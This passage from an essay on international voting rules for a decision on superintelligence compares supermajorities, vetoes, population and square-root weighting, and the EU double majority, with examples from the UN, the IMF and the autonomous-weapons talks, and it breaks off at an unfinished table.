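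One reply is that a bias can be justified. Goodin and List point to criminal trials, where a presumption of innocence makes it harder to convict than to acquit. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* replies to critics who rely on May's theorem that a rule that breaks neutrality needs a justification, but many are available. Its example is public spending, where a supermajority rule can offset the influence of special interests that push for more. AI companies would be such a special interest if they stood to profit from permission while everyone shared the risk. But industries that feared competition from AI might lobby just as hard for a ban, so this argument alone doesn't settle which way the bias should go.

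The formula partly answers Ganghof. When 193 voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, very different views about how much harm a mistake would do lead to thresholds between 48% and 59%. The two sides could compromise within that range without giving up much. Whether the threshold should be much higher depends mainly on how much of their information voters have in common and how well they judge. Both are factual questions that people can investigate without first agreeing on the value of future generations.

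Goodin and List also describe a supermajority that favours neither side. Permission would need two thirds, prohibition would also need two thirds, and if neither got there the vote would count as a tie. They prove that no rule can combine all three of the following:

- equal treatment of the two options
- a veto for minorities
- a clear result whenever one side has more votes

Under a simple majority rule, a minority cannot block permission to build. An ordinary supermajority rule lets a large enough minority block it, but treats the two sides unequally because permission needs more votes than refusal. Requiring a supermajority for either verdict treats both sides equally, but the vote may then produce no verdict.

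A decision rule also needs an outcome for ties. Goodin and List imagine a mild drug that the state licenses if it is 90% certain that the drug works, and bans if it is 90% certain that the drug does more harm than good. Otherwise, shops may sell the drug as a folk remedy without official approval. In a federation, each member could decide for itself after a tie.

That would not work for superintelligence, because one country that chose to build it could put all the others at risk. A better compromise might be to allow inspected experiments on parts of such a system while forbidding anyone to complete one. This would give supporters of building some of what they want, and might produce evidence that would make a later vote clearer. But nobody could build superintelligence in the meantime, so the rule would still favour the ban to some extent.

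### Two thirds at the United Nations and 85% at the IMF

The UN General Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority. If all 193 members voted yes or no, 129 would have to vote yes, and 65 could block the motion. With abstentions, fewer yes votes can be enough. The AI governance draft that a UN committee approved by 79 votes to 57 would have failed a two-thirds test, because it would have needed 114 votes to pass against 57.

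Such a result would look very different under Condorcet's formula. If 79 countries voted to permit building and 57 voted against, the margin of 22 would put the odds of safety at more than 7,000 to 1, assuming p is 0.6 and the votes are independent. But governments also vote with their allies and for reasons unrelated to safety, so the evidence would be far weaker. A two-thirds rule makes some allowance for this, although the people who chose it can't have calculated it for this purpose.

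The International Monetary Fund (IMF) sets a higher threshold and weights votes mainly by the size of each member's economy. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), amendments and changes to members' quotas, which largely determine their votes, need 85% of the voting power. The United States, with more than 15%, is the only country that can block these decisions alone. If 193 countries had equal votes, an 85% threshold would require 165 of them, and 29 could block a motion.

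High thresholds can also make voting weights hard to change. Forethought reports that China and Europe have too few votes at the IMF and the United States too many, but that the 85% requirement is delaying changes. An organisation that used this rule for superintelligence could find it hard to correct its weights as countries' populations, economies or AI industries changed.

Under the IMF's 85% rule, the United States could defeat a motion that every other country supported. It could keep a ban in place if the motion was to permit building, or keep building legal if the motion was to prohibit it. The high threshold therefore wouldn't prevent one country's mistakes from deciding the result.

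## Should every state have a veto?

A unanimity rule would let each of the 193 UN members block a decision on its own, a power that only the United States has under the IMF's 85% rule. The moral argument for a veto applies mainly to a decision to permit superintelligence, while the practical argument applies mainly to a decision to prohibit it.

### Consent to a risk of death

The moral argument for a veto is that nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their agreement. If so, a majority cannot authorise superintelligence, because those who voted no would face the same risk of extinction as those who voted yes. Similarly, a majority of a ship's passengers would have no right to make everyone aboard play Russian roulette, even for a prize that all the survivors would share.

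Economists have a more general version of this argument, which Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, attribute to Wicksell and to Buchanan and Tullock. It holds that unanimity is the only rule under which a group acts only if nobody ends up worse off than before. But "before" means the default, so if building superintelligence is already legal, unanimity protects developers from losing that freedom and does not protect the people they put at risk.

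A 10% chance of extinction is very different from the risks people routinely impose on each other without permission, such as the risk drivers pose to pedestrians. The risk from any one driver is tiny, most people benefit from roads, and many pedestrians also drive. If tests brought the risk of extinction down to the level of a plane journey, the case for a veto would be much weaker, though governments would still have to agree that the tests were right.

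A government's approval is also a poor substitute for the consent of its citizens. All 193 governments could approve superintelligence while billions of people opposed it. Requiring every person's consent would not work either, because if only one person in a million refused, that would still be about 8,000 people. Haggstrom accepted this when he asked for a solid majority of the world's population instead.

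The hardest objection is that patients who would die without a cure haven't consented to a refusal either. Defenders of the veto can answer that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, but a ban also uses force to stop other people from building something that might save lives. The defenders' better reply is that the law already stops researchers from testing a promising drug on people who have refused it, even when the results could save many others. This comparison supports a veto over permission only for those who would respect the refusal no matter how many lives were at stake.

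States have a separate claim to a veto, based on sovereignty. *Lit review of some international organisations* traces the rule of equal votes and a veto for every state to traditional international law, in which a treaty binds only the states that accept it. But that principle only entitles a state to stay out of a treaty, not to stop others from joining. In April 2013, days after three states had blocked the Arms Trade Treaty under a consensus rule, the General Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3. The treaty did not bind the three objectors.

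This compromise works badly for superintelligence. A country that stayed out of a ban could build a system that killed people everywhere, and exempting a country that refused permission would not protect it from a system built elsewhere. Sovereignty gives a government some claim to decide what happens in its own laboratories, but if the work there could kill people abroad, the principle of consent counts against letting that government veto a ban.

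### The chance of agreement and the price of a vote

Even when nearly every government is willing, unanimity among 193 is unlikely. If each agrees independently with probability p, the chance that all agree is p^193. The table also shows this chance if the governments follow 36 leaders, which leaves only 36 independent decisions.

| Chance that each agrees | All 193 agree | All 36 leaders agree |
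|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 82% | 96% |
| 99% | 14% | 70% |
| 95% | 0.005% | 16% |

Each of the 193 states would have to be about 99.6% likely to agree for a motion to have an even chance of passing. The same figures apply to both motions, so unanimity would almost certainly preserve whichever default was in force.

These calculations assume that every government that votes no actually opposes the motion. Under unanimity, a government that supports a motion can still threaten to vote no unless the others pay it. Suppose permission would bring total gains worth 100 units, and ten governments each demand 15 for their votes. Their demands add up to 150, more than the total gains, so the deal collapses, even though smaller payments could have left every country better off. With a two-thirds threshold, the motion could pass without the 64 governments that demand the most.

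Some demands for payment are reasonable. A poor country that would share the risk but receive none of the profits could fairly ask for some of them before it agreed. Other governments can't easily tell this apart from extortion, because both begin with a refusal to agree. A government could also demand payment for supporting a prohibition, by threatening to veto it and let a dangerous project continue.

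### Can a veto lead to more wrong approvals?

A veto seems to be the safest protection against approving something dangerous. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that it can have the opposite effect. They studied juries whose members all want the right verdict but have different evidence. Their reasoning also applies to governments voting on a motion to permit:

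1. A vote matters only if it changes the result. Under unanimity, one government's no changes the result only if the other 192 have all voted yes.
2. Suppose the other governments simply follow their own tests. A government whose test points to danger can reason that its vote matters only if 192 other tests pointed to safety. It should therefore distrust its own test and vote yes.
3. Every government can reason this way. But if they all vote yes whatever their tests show, their votes contain no information. A government with an alarming test should then trust it and vote no.
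4. The equilibrium, in which no government gains by changing its behaviour, lies between these extremes. Governments with reassuring tests always vote yes. Those with alarming tests vote yes with a probability s that leaves them indifferent between yes and no.

Take 193 governments whose tests are each right 60% of the time, and suppose that safe and unsafe systems are equally likely and both mistakes are equally bad. Each government votes yes with probability 0.6 + 0.4s if the system is safe, and 0.4 + 0.6s if it is unsafe. An alarming test makes danger 1.5 times as likely as safety, so the 192 yes votes must exactly cancel it:

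((0.6 + 0.4s) / (0.4 + 0.6s))^192 = 1.5

The solution is s ≈ 0.99, meaning that almost all governments whose tests look alarming still vote yes. An unsafe system gets all 193 votes about 30% of the time, compared with about 44% for a safe one. With a simple majority, the same governments would be wrong only 0.25% of the time.

More voters would not solve the problem. Under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent person stays above a fixed minimum however large the jury becomes. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this the "Jury Paradox".

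The danger is much smaller if governments fear a wrong approval more than a wrong refusal. If a wrong approval is 100 times as bad, an unsafe system in the model has about one chance in 2.5 million of passing under unanimity. But a safe system has only about one chance in 16,000, compared with about 97% under the 103-vote threshold, so unanimity would amount to a permanent ban.

### What if voters talk first?

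Governments would negotiate for months or years before a vote on superintelligence, but the jurors in this model never speak to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds two features of real trials, limited discussion and the possibility of a mistrial. With either one, it finds conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity performs better than any other rule.

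Governments could discuss the decision through a trial ballot in which each reports its test result. If they all consider the two mistakes equally bad, they can agree to approve the system whenever at least 97 of the 193 tests are reassuring. They then all vote the same way, so a unanimity rule gives the same result as an honest majority vote.

This works less well if governments disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other. On the figures used earlier, a government that cared mainly about people alive today might accept 93 reassuring tests, while one that gave great weight to future generations might require 114. The second government could use its veto to enforce its standard, so the first might report an alarming test as reassuring to help reach 114, and the trial ballot would no longer be reliable. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports that Feddersen himself later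 doubted that unanimity encourages discussion as well as some people had thought.

If a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, one dissenting juror can cause a new trial but can't secure an acquittal. A similar rule for superintelligence would require more tests and another vote whenever governments disagreed. But 193 governments would probably disagree every time, so the default would stay in force.

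A milder change would let governments abstain without blocking a motion, as European Union treaties allow in foreign policy. A World Economic Forum article (2015) reported strong support for unanimity with this "constructive abstention" over ordinary unanimity. A government with an inconclusive test could abstain, and one with clear evidence of danger could still veto. In the earlier ten-country example, the single abstention would no longer stop the motion, but any of the three opponents still could.

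### Vetoes when nobody can enforce the result

Voting models usually assume that the losers obey. International bodies often can't enforce their decisions, and Maggi and Morelli (2006) use this to explain why so many organisations require unanimity.

In their model, countries vote on a joint action that works only if everyone takes part. Each country gets the same benefit B, but some have a low cost and others a high cost, with B between the two. Low-cost countries support the action, and high-cost countries oppose it. If an outside authority could enforce the result, the best threshold would be

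(high cost − B) / (high cost − low cost).

Suppose the joint action is a ban on superintelligence, which brings each country a benefit of 10. Against that, countries that give up little lose 6, and those that give up a promising AI industry lose 18. The best voting threshold is then (18 − 10) / (18 − 6), or two thirds. An outvoted country loses a net 8 by obeying, so it will break the ban unless cooperation on later decisions is worth more than that.

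Let δ be the value a country puts on a benefit at the next decision, as a fraction of the same benefit now. If cooperation brings an average benefit of 1 per decision, its future value is δ / (1 − δ). To match a loss of 8, δ must be at least 8/9, or about 0.89. If a rare vote on superintelligence had ten times the usual stakes, the loss would be 80 and δ would have to be almost 0.99. A government that expects to lose power next year, or expects superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage, would probably not be that patient.

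Under unanimity, no country has to obey a decision it voted against, so countries only need to coordinate. This is why Maggi and Morelli find unanimity best whenever δ is too low to sustain a majority rule. A higher supermajority doesn't help, because raising the threshold from two thirds to 85% leaves fewer countries outvoted, but each still gains 8 by breaking the ban. Maggi and Morelli also find that an organisation may do best to use unanimity for its most sensitive decisions and majority voting for technical ones, as the European Union does.

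Like Buchanan and Tullock's analysis, the model assumes that countries choose the rule before they know which side they will be on. Compensation could persuade some outvoted countries to comply, but it would also encourage supporters to vote no in the hope of being paid. Inspections and sanctions strong enough to make cheating unprofitable would restore the case for a majority rule.

This argument supports a veto over prohibition for countries whose cooperation a ban needs. It doesn't justify a veto for a country with no prospect of building superintelligence, so it points towards vetoes for a few powerful states.

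For a motion to permit superintelligence, the argument is reversed. An existing ban works only while every country able to build superintelligence obeys it. If one government vetoed permission, the other 192 would have to keep obeying a rule they had voted to end. The countries with the most to gain from superintelligence would have little reason to do so, whatever the vetoing government's moral right to refuse. A veto over permission is easier to defend morally than a veto over prohibition, but it depends on inspections and sanctions that a veto over prohibition doesn't need.

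### The climate convention's missing voting rule

Maggi and Morelli observe that organisations tend to move from unanimity to majority voting and not back. The members of the UN climate convention have never managed that move. The convention, agreed in 1992, left them to adopt rules of procedure at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. Rule 42 of the draft offered options for deciding by majority if attempts at consensus failed. But members had to adopt the rules by consensus, and Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting on matters of substance. Ever since, the conferences have applied the draft rules without rule 42 and made their decisions by consensus.

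Chairs have handled objections differently. At Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of countries including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela objected to the Copenhagen Accord, and the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it. A year later in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to a new set of agreements. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa, declared them adopted, saying that consensus did not give one delegation a veto. The strict definition of consensus does not allow this, and in 2013 the president of the Arms Trade Treaty conference refused to do it. On a motion to permit superintelligence, the result could depend on which precedent the chair follows.

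Countries adopted the Paris Agreement by consensus in 2015, and nearly all of them joined it. But the agreement lets each country set its own target for cutting emissions. Governments could not make a ban on superintelligence acceptable in this way, because a single country with a weak target could defeat the ban's purpose. A treaty that left its voting rule for later could also end up requiring consensus because its members never agreed on another rule.

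### Autonomous weapons in Geneva and New York

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years. In September 2026, they agreed on a text defining these weapons as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

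The next step was a conference in Geneva that November. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. If all 98 belonged to the convention, they made up 77% of its members, more than enough for a two-thirds majority. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons.

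*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark text that delegations still dispute. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", but the instrument was no longer described as binding. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. Under the final text, an expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

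The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. But members avoided a veto by weakening the agreement, and Russia and the United States gave up very little. They can object again when members discuss whether the instrument should be binding.

Supporters of a treaty had already turned to the General Assembly, where they can outvote objectors. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) records that the first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In November 2024, a committee of the Assembly voted 161 to 3 for talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The UN General Assembly's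 *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6. In autumn 2026, the committee approved another resolution by 163 to 5, according to Legal AF's *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE* (2026).

None of these votes produced a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* explains that the 2025 resolution asked the Geneva forum to complete the elements of an agreement. The majority in New York thus sent the work back to a body where any member could block it. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

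A single objector has much less power in the General Assembly. From 2022 to 2025, its disarmament committee approved a yearly resolution on the illegal trade in small arms without a vote. In October 2026, the United States objected and lost by 178 to 1, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択* (2026). But the resolution was only a recommendation, so the United States did not have to change its policy. Governments can accept majority voting more easily when losing has so little effect on them.

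In Geneva, autonomous weapons were legal by default, so the consensus rule helped the countries that wanted to keep developing them. If a treaty had already banned the weapons, the same rule would have let any one of the 98 supporters of binding rules keep the ban in place, however strongly Russia and the United States wanted to lift it.

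## Should votes be counted by state or by population?

If no country has a veto, the result depends on how much each country's vote counts. The UN General Assembly gives each member one vote, so the vote of a country of nine thousand people counts as much as that of a country of more than a billion. The obvious alternative is to weight each country's vote by its population.

The table shows how small a group could control the result under each system if every member voted yes or no. The 2026 population estimates for each country come from Worldometer's *Population by country*, and the world total of 8.3 billion comes from *All countries*, a table by INED, the French institute for demographic studies. Both use UN figures.

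| What the group can do | One vote per state | Votes weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a motion by simple majority | 97 members, with as little as 3.4% of the world's people | The 7 most populous members |
| Pass a motion by two thirds | 129 members, with as little as 8.8% | The 18 most populous members |
| Block a two-thirds majority | 65 members, with as little as 0.9% | India and China |

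The 129 least populous members together have about 727 million people, roughly half as many as India. If votes were weighted by population, India and China could block a two-thirds majority because they have 34.8% of the world's people. With the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, they would have 51.1% and could pass a motion by simple majority against the other 186 members.

### The case for one vote per state

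Sovereign equality is the principle that no state, however large, has legal authority over another. Each government would have to enforce a ban on superintelligence in its own territory, and each would give up the same legal freedom. Governments are also used to equal votes. Forethought reports that after the Second World War, about 45% of intergovernmental organisations decided by majority and 35% by unanimity, both with equal votes, while only 20% weighted votes. Most of that 20% weighted them by money or trade, and developing countries campaigned against the practice in the 1960s and 1970s.

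Giving each state an equal vote would also give small peoples some protection. The 9,362 inhabitants of Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, could reasonably fear that a large country with superintelligence would end their self-government. If votes were weighted by population, their vote would almost never affect the outcome.

This argument is weaker when the danger is extinction. In a vote on how to respond to rising seas, Tuvaluans could say that they might lose their whole country while Indians would lose only part of theirs. But in an extinction every individual would lose the same thing, so it is hard to see why each Tuvaluan's share of a vote should be 158,000 times as large as each Indian's.

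Counting by state also protects peoples unevenly. Europe has 743 million people and 43 votes in the General Assembly, while India has twice as many people and one vote. Taiwan has 23 million people, more than any of the 129 least populous UN members, but it would have no vote because it is not a member.

### Governments' votes and people's votes

Weighting votes by population doesn't give everyone an equal vote if governments cast the votes. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) gives an example. Suppose 30 million Italians support a proposal, while 29 million Italians and all 43 million Spaniards oppose it. Italy's minister votes yes with a weight of 59 million and outvotes Spain's 43 million, although opponents outnumber supporters by 72 million to 30 million.

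The seven most populous countries could therefore permit superintelligence by simple majority even if only just over half of the people in each, about a quarter of humanity, were in favour. With one vote per state, the 129 smallest states could reach a two-thirds majority with the support of about 4.4% of humanity. These are extreme cases, but even they assume that every government votes as most of its people want. Many governments wouldn't, and some rule people who cannot vote them out. China's government would cast 17% of the vote if votes were weighted by population, though it has not won a free national election.

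In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) propose weighting a government's vote by how much public support it reveals. If a dictator's vote has nothing to do with what the population wants, it deserves less weight than the vote of a smaller country whose government listens to its people.

Giving dictatorships full weight would let a dictator speak for a billion people without asking them. Giving them low weight would leave their people with little say abroad and none at home, even though they run the same risk as everyone else. Somebody would also have to decide which governments listen to their people, and the governments marked down would have little reason to obey the result. Neither option is satisfactory, so there is a good case for asking people directly.

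A worldwide referendum would count the 29 million Italians who disagreed with their government. In Barberà and Jackson's model, a direct vote by everyone is the most efficient arrangement, because no information gets lost between citizens and their representatives. A referendum would also shift influence between countries, because population weights include children, who probably couldn't vote. Japan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have similar populations, 122 million and 116 million. But half of the Congolese are under 16 and half of the Japanese are over 50, so Japan would have far more voters.

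Authoritarian governments would still control the polling stations, the newspapers and the count. A random sample of citizens would be cheaper to run and easier to supervise, and its members could spend weeks hearing evidence. A sample of 1,000 people would contain about 178 Indians, 170 Chinese and 42 Americans, and would have about a one in 900 chance of including anyone from Tuvalu. Its margin of error would be about three percentage points, so it couldn't settle a close vote. People in every country would also need to be able to answer privately and without fear, which a government that doesn't allow free elections might not permit.

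### Penrose's square-root law

If governments do cast the votes, population weights may give people in large countries too much influence. Lionel Penrose made this argument just after the Second World War, when he was studying votes in the United Nations. As Życzkowski and Słomczyński explain it, a citizen affects an international decision only if two things happen:

1. The citizen's vote decides the national result. This requires everyone else to split evenly. If N people each vote yes or no at random and independently, the chance is about √(2/(πN)). A country with four times as many people gives each of them half the chance.
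2. The country's vote decides the international result. The chance of this is roughly proportional to the country's voting weight, w.

Each citizen's influence is therefore proportional to w/√N. It is the same for everyone if each country's weight is proportional to the square root of its population.

| | India | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 2026 | 1,476,625,576 | 349,035,494 | 9,362 |
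| Chance that one person decides the national vote | 1 in 48,200 | 1 in 23,400 | 1 in 121 |
| Square-root weight | 38,427 | 18,682 | 97 |
| Weight if Tuvalu's is 1 | 397 | 193 | 1 |

The second row treats every resident as a voter. With one vote per state, a Tuvaluan would have 397 times as much influence as an Indian, because a single voter is much more likely to decide the national vote in Tuvalu than in India. Population weights would reverse this ratio, and square-root weights would give the two voters equal influence.

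### A threshold to match the weights

A country's power to change results can differ from its voting weight. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes under simple majority rule. The member with 2 votes can never change the result, while the other three are equally powerful, since any two of them win. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), Brams and Affuso showed in 1976 that this had happened to Luxembourg, which had a vote but no power in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community.

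Życzkowski and Słomczyński's proposal for the European Union, which the press called the Jagiellonian compromise, sets the threshold so that this doesn't happen. Countries get square-root weights, and a motion passes if it wins more than this share of the total weight:

q = ½ × (1 + √(sum of all populations) / (sum of the square roots of the populations))

At that level, each country's chance of changing the result almost exactly matches its weight. For the 27 members the EU had in 2010, q was about 61.5%. It falls as membership grows, and would be about 55.5% for the 193 UN members. A simpler formula, ½ + 1/√(πM) for M members, ignores how people are distributed among the countries and gives 54.1% for the UN.

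Under this system India would have 4.6% of the total weight, China 4.5% and the United States 2.2%. India and China could no longer block a motion together, and a coalition of the most populous countries would need 44 members to pass one. The 129 smallest members would together have 31% of the weight, too little to pass or block a motion without other members' votes.

The compromise still favours the default. In a large body where every country voted at random, a motion would pass only about 16% of the time. Supporters of a simple majority could fairly object that equal influence for citizens doesn't require equal treatment of the two outcomes, yet the compromise trades one against the other.

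### Do people vote independently?

Penrose's law assumes that each person votes independently, as if by tossing a coin. If India's 1.5 billion people did that, the two sides would typically finish about 31,000 votes apart, a gap of 0.002%. Real elections in large countries are almost never that close. Gelman and colleagues tested the law against American and European elections and rejected it. They found that a person's chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly inversely proportional to the population, not to its square root. If so, weights proportional to population are roughly fair, and square-root weights give people in large countries too little influence.

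Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that voters' opinions are correlated, but argue that the correlations differ between issues, change over time and may be weakening. They therefore think a rule meant to last should assume independence. That is reasonable for a council that votes on many issues, such as fisheries and banking. But a vote on superintelligence concerns a single question, and people in the same country would hear about it from the same broadcasters and politicians. Opinion would probably be most uniform where the government controls the news.

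Barberà and Jackson look for the rule that gives the greatest total benefit, and find that each country's weight should equal the expected surplus of its winning side over its losing side. If 62% of a country favours building and 38% opposes it, the surplus is 24% of the population. To estimate the surplus in advance, they divide each country into blocs, such as farmers or union members. They assume that everyone in a bloc thinks alike and that different blocs decide independently. The weights depend on how each country is divided into blocs. In the table below, Tuvalu's weight is always 1.

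| How people form opinions | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Each person decides alone | 397 | 193 |
| In blocs of one million people | About 3,300 | About 1,600 |
| In the same number of blocs in every country | About 158,000 | About 37,000 |

In the second row, Tuvalu forms a single small bloc of 9,362 people. In the last row, the weights are proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson think reality lies between blocs of a fixed size and a fixed number of blocs, because the smallest countries surely have fewer blocs than the largest, but large countries probably have bigger ones. India's proper weight could then be anything from a few thousand to over a hundred thousand times Tuvalu's. Even the low end of that range is far above the equal weight India would have under one vote per state.

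The method maximises total benefit, but someone who cares more about equality might choose another. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reviews research showing that square-root weights achieve both aims when people's opinions are unrelated. When everyone in a country thinks alike, maximising total benefit requires weights proportional to population, while giving each person equal benefit requires equal votes for each country. If all Tuvaluans agree with each other, and all Indians do too, a Tuvaluan is as likely as an Indian to get the result they want only if the two countries have equal power.

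The method also assumes that opinions in different countries are independent, which is doubtful, and it leaves the threshold to be set separately.

### The European Union's double majority

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, uses a double majority for many decisions. Lewik's *Qualified majority for acting in the Council of the European Union* quotes the treaty rule that a motion needs the support of at least 55% of the members, representing at least 65% of the population. A blocking minority on the population count must include at least four members, so three large countries cannot stop a law by themselves. An abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

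A global version of this rule would require support from 107 of the 193 UN members, representing about 5.4 billion people. The 16 most populous countries could barely meet the population test on their own, but they would need 91 more members to meet the state test. Small countries also could not pass anything without large ones. The AI governance draft that won 79 votes in a UN committee would have been 28 states short.

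Several groups could block a motion:

- The 87 least populous members could do so on the state count, with 2.4% of the world's people.
- India and China have 34.8% of the population and would need slightly more than 35%. They would also need two more countries to make up the minimum of four, and those two would have to add about 16 million people.
- The United States and China have only 21.2%. Without India, they would need at least five other countries, for example Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh.

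The two leading AI-developing countries therefore could not defeat a motion to prohibit superintelligence, or pass one to permit it, by themselves, although they might still refuse to obey a prohibition. A double majority protects the default more than either test would alone, because a motion must pass both. The EU raises the state test to 72% for proposals that don't come from its executive, the European Commission, or from its foreign policy chief, according to EUR-Lex. If that threshold applied worldwide, 55 members with 0.6% of humanity could block a motion.

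The best argument for a double majority may be that it looks like a fair compromise between equal states and equal people. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* cites a proposal to use one at the IMF to balance sovereign equality and economic power. But Życzkowski and Słomczyński argue that the population test favours the largest countries and the state test favours the smallest, while medium-sized countries lose influence. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, varied the EU's thresholds and found that even the best ones left members' power far from what the square-root law prescribes.

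The double majority doesn't stop governments from overruling their own citizens either. Życzkowski and Słomczyński describe a union of seven countries where a motion needs only a simple majority of countries and of population. Three countries have one million people each, three have 16 million each and one has 49 million. A motion passes with four countries and 52% of the population, even though 61% of the people oppose it. The 65% test would have stopped that motion, but it only guarantees the support of about a third of the people, since governments representing 65% of the population might each have the backing of barely half their citizens.

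### Forethought's case for fixed weights

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) rejects both one vote per country and one vote per person. Forethought thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could quickly lead to superintelligence. If that happened fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to act as a world government. If countries ran that project jointly, the voting rule they had chosen for it could become the rule for governing everyone.

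Forethought objects that one vote per country would give small countries arbitrary and undemocratic amounts of power. It says people in around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Only 63 UN members are small enough for that, and the count reaches about 100 only if it includes dependent territories, but the objection holds with 63. Weighted votes would also be easier for the United States to accept. Population weights would raise its share from 0.5% to 4.2%, though India and China would each have about four times the US share.

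The objection to one vote per person is that a country could win votes by creating voters. After AGI, populations could grow very quickly through digital citizens (AI systems with the rights of citizens) or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. On today's figures, the United States would need about 7.6 billion digital citizens to have a majority of the world's population, which might be possible if they could be copied like software.

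Forethought therefore prefers weights that are larger for larger countries but fixed in advance. It admits that fixed weights could become very disproportionate as populations change. This would happen even without digital citizens. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's population is growing by 3.2% a year, which would double it in about 22 years, while China's is shrinking. Forethought suggests that the project should have a temporary arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. This would help, but countries that had gained from the old weights might refuse to change them, as has happened at the IMF.

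The danger from digital citizens is much smaller for a vote held before anyone has built superintelligence. Countries could agree to count only human beings, using UN estimates from a fixed date and updating them before each later vote. The danger would become serious if the same body had to vote again after permitting superintelligence, such as on whether to stop a project already under way. By then some people might argue that digital minds deserve votes in their own right. If a country could make as many of them as it liked, giving each one an equal vote would let whoever had the most computers decide the outcome.

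Forethought would also leave out most authoritarian governments and let a coalition of democracies run the project. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It adds that moral diversity increases far more in going from one ruler to 100 million represented people than in going from hundreds of millions to eight billion.

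That may be right about the range of values a project would reflect, but it is a weak reason to exclude people from a vote on whether to accept a risk of death. Somebody who likes strong leaders has as much to lose from extinction as a democrat. A few hundred million people also cannot consent to that risk for the billions left out. Excluding China would leave one of the two main AI-developing countries outside any agreement to wait.

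## Should those with more at stake have more votes?

Forethought's suggestion to leave out people under authoritarian governments conflicts with the all-affected principle, under which a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. Goodin supports the principle in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), even though it may mean giving the whole world a vote. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argues that an ideal democracy needs to limit only what people vote on, not who votes.

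The all-affected principle is often hard to apply because nobody knows whom a decision will affect. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, ask whether it covers everyone a decision might affect, or only those it probably or actually will. The distinction hardly matters for superintelligence, since a disaster would kill everyone and a success would probably change everyone's life. A vote among only the countries developing AI would violate the principle under any of these interpretations.

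Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. They think equal votes are fair when stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little to lose overrule people with a lot to lose. AI researchers would get no extra votes for their technical knowledge, because knowledge doesn't count as a stake, but they could still persuade others.

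Angell and Huseby illustrate the idea with three people and three decisions, each of which matters enormously to a different person and slightly to the other two. With equal votes, the two who hardly care can outvote the third every time, so each person can lose the decision that matters most to her. If people instead have votes proportional to their stakes in each decision, each person wins the one that matters most to her.

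Brighouse and Fleurbaey also give a mathematical argument. Suppose each person's voting weight equals how much she would gain or lose from a motion, and everyone votes in her own interest. The yes votes then add up to the total gains and the no votes to the total losses, so the motion passes exactly when it does more good than harm.

### Does extinction make everyone's stake equal?

Extinction would kill everyone, rich or poor, in every country, so weighting votes by stakes seems to give each person one vote. But people would lose different numbers of years of life, and some would gain more than others if superintelligence went well. For example, it might cure a dying patient but put a healthy worker out of a job.

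Suppose building superintelligence carries a 35% risk of killing everyone and otherwise adds 20 years to each life. Someone with R years left can expect 0.65 × (R + 20) years if it is built, a change of 13 − 0.35R. People with 10 years left gain 9.5 expected years, and people with 50 years left lose 4.5. Suppose also that 40% of voters are in the first group, 60% are in the second, and everyone votes for whichever option gives them the longer expected life. The table shows the result for a motion to permit building that needs a simple majority.

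| What sets a person's voting weight | Weight with 10 years left | Weight with 50 years left | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
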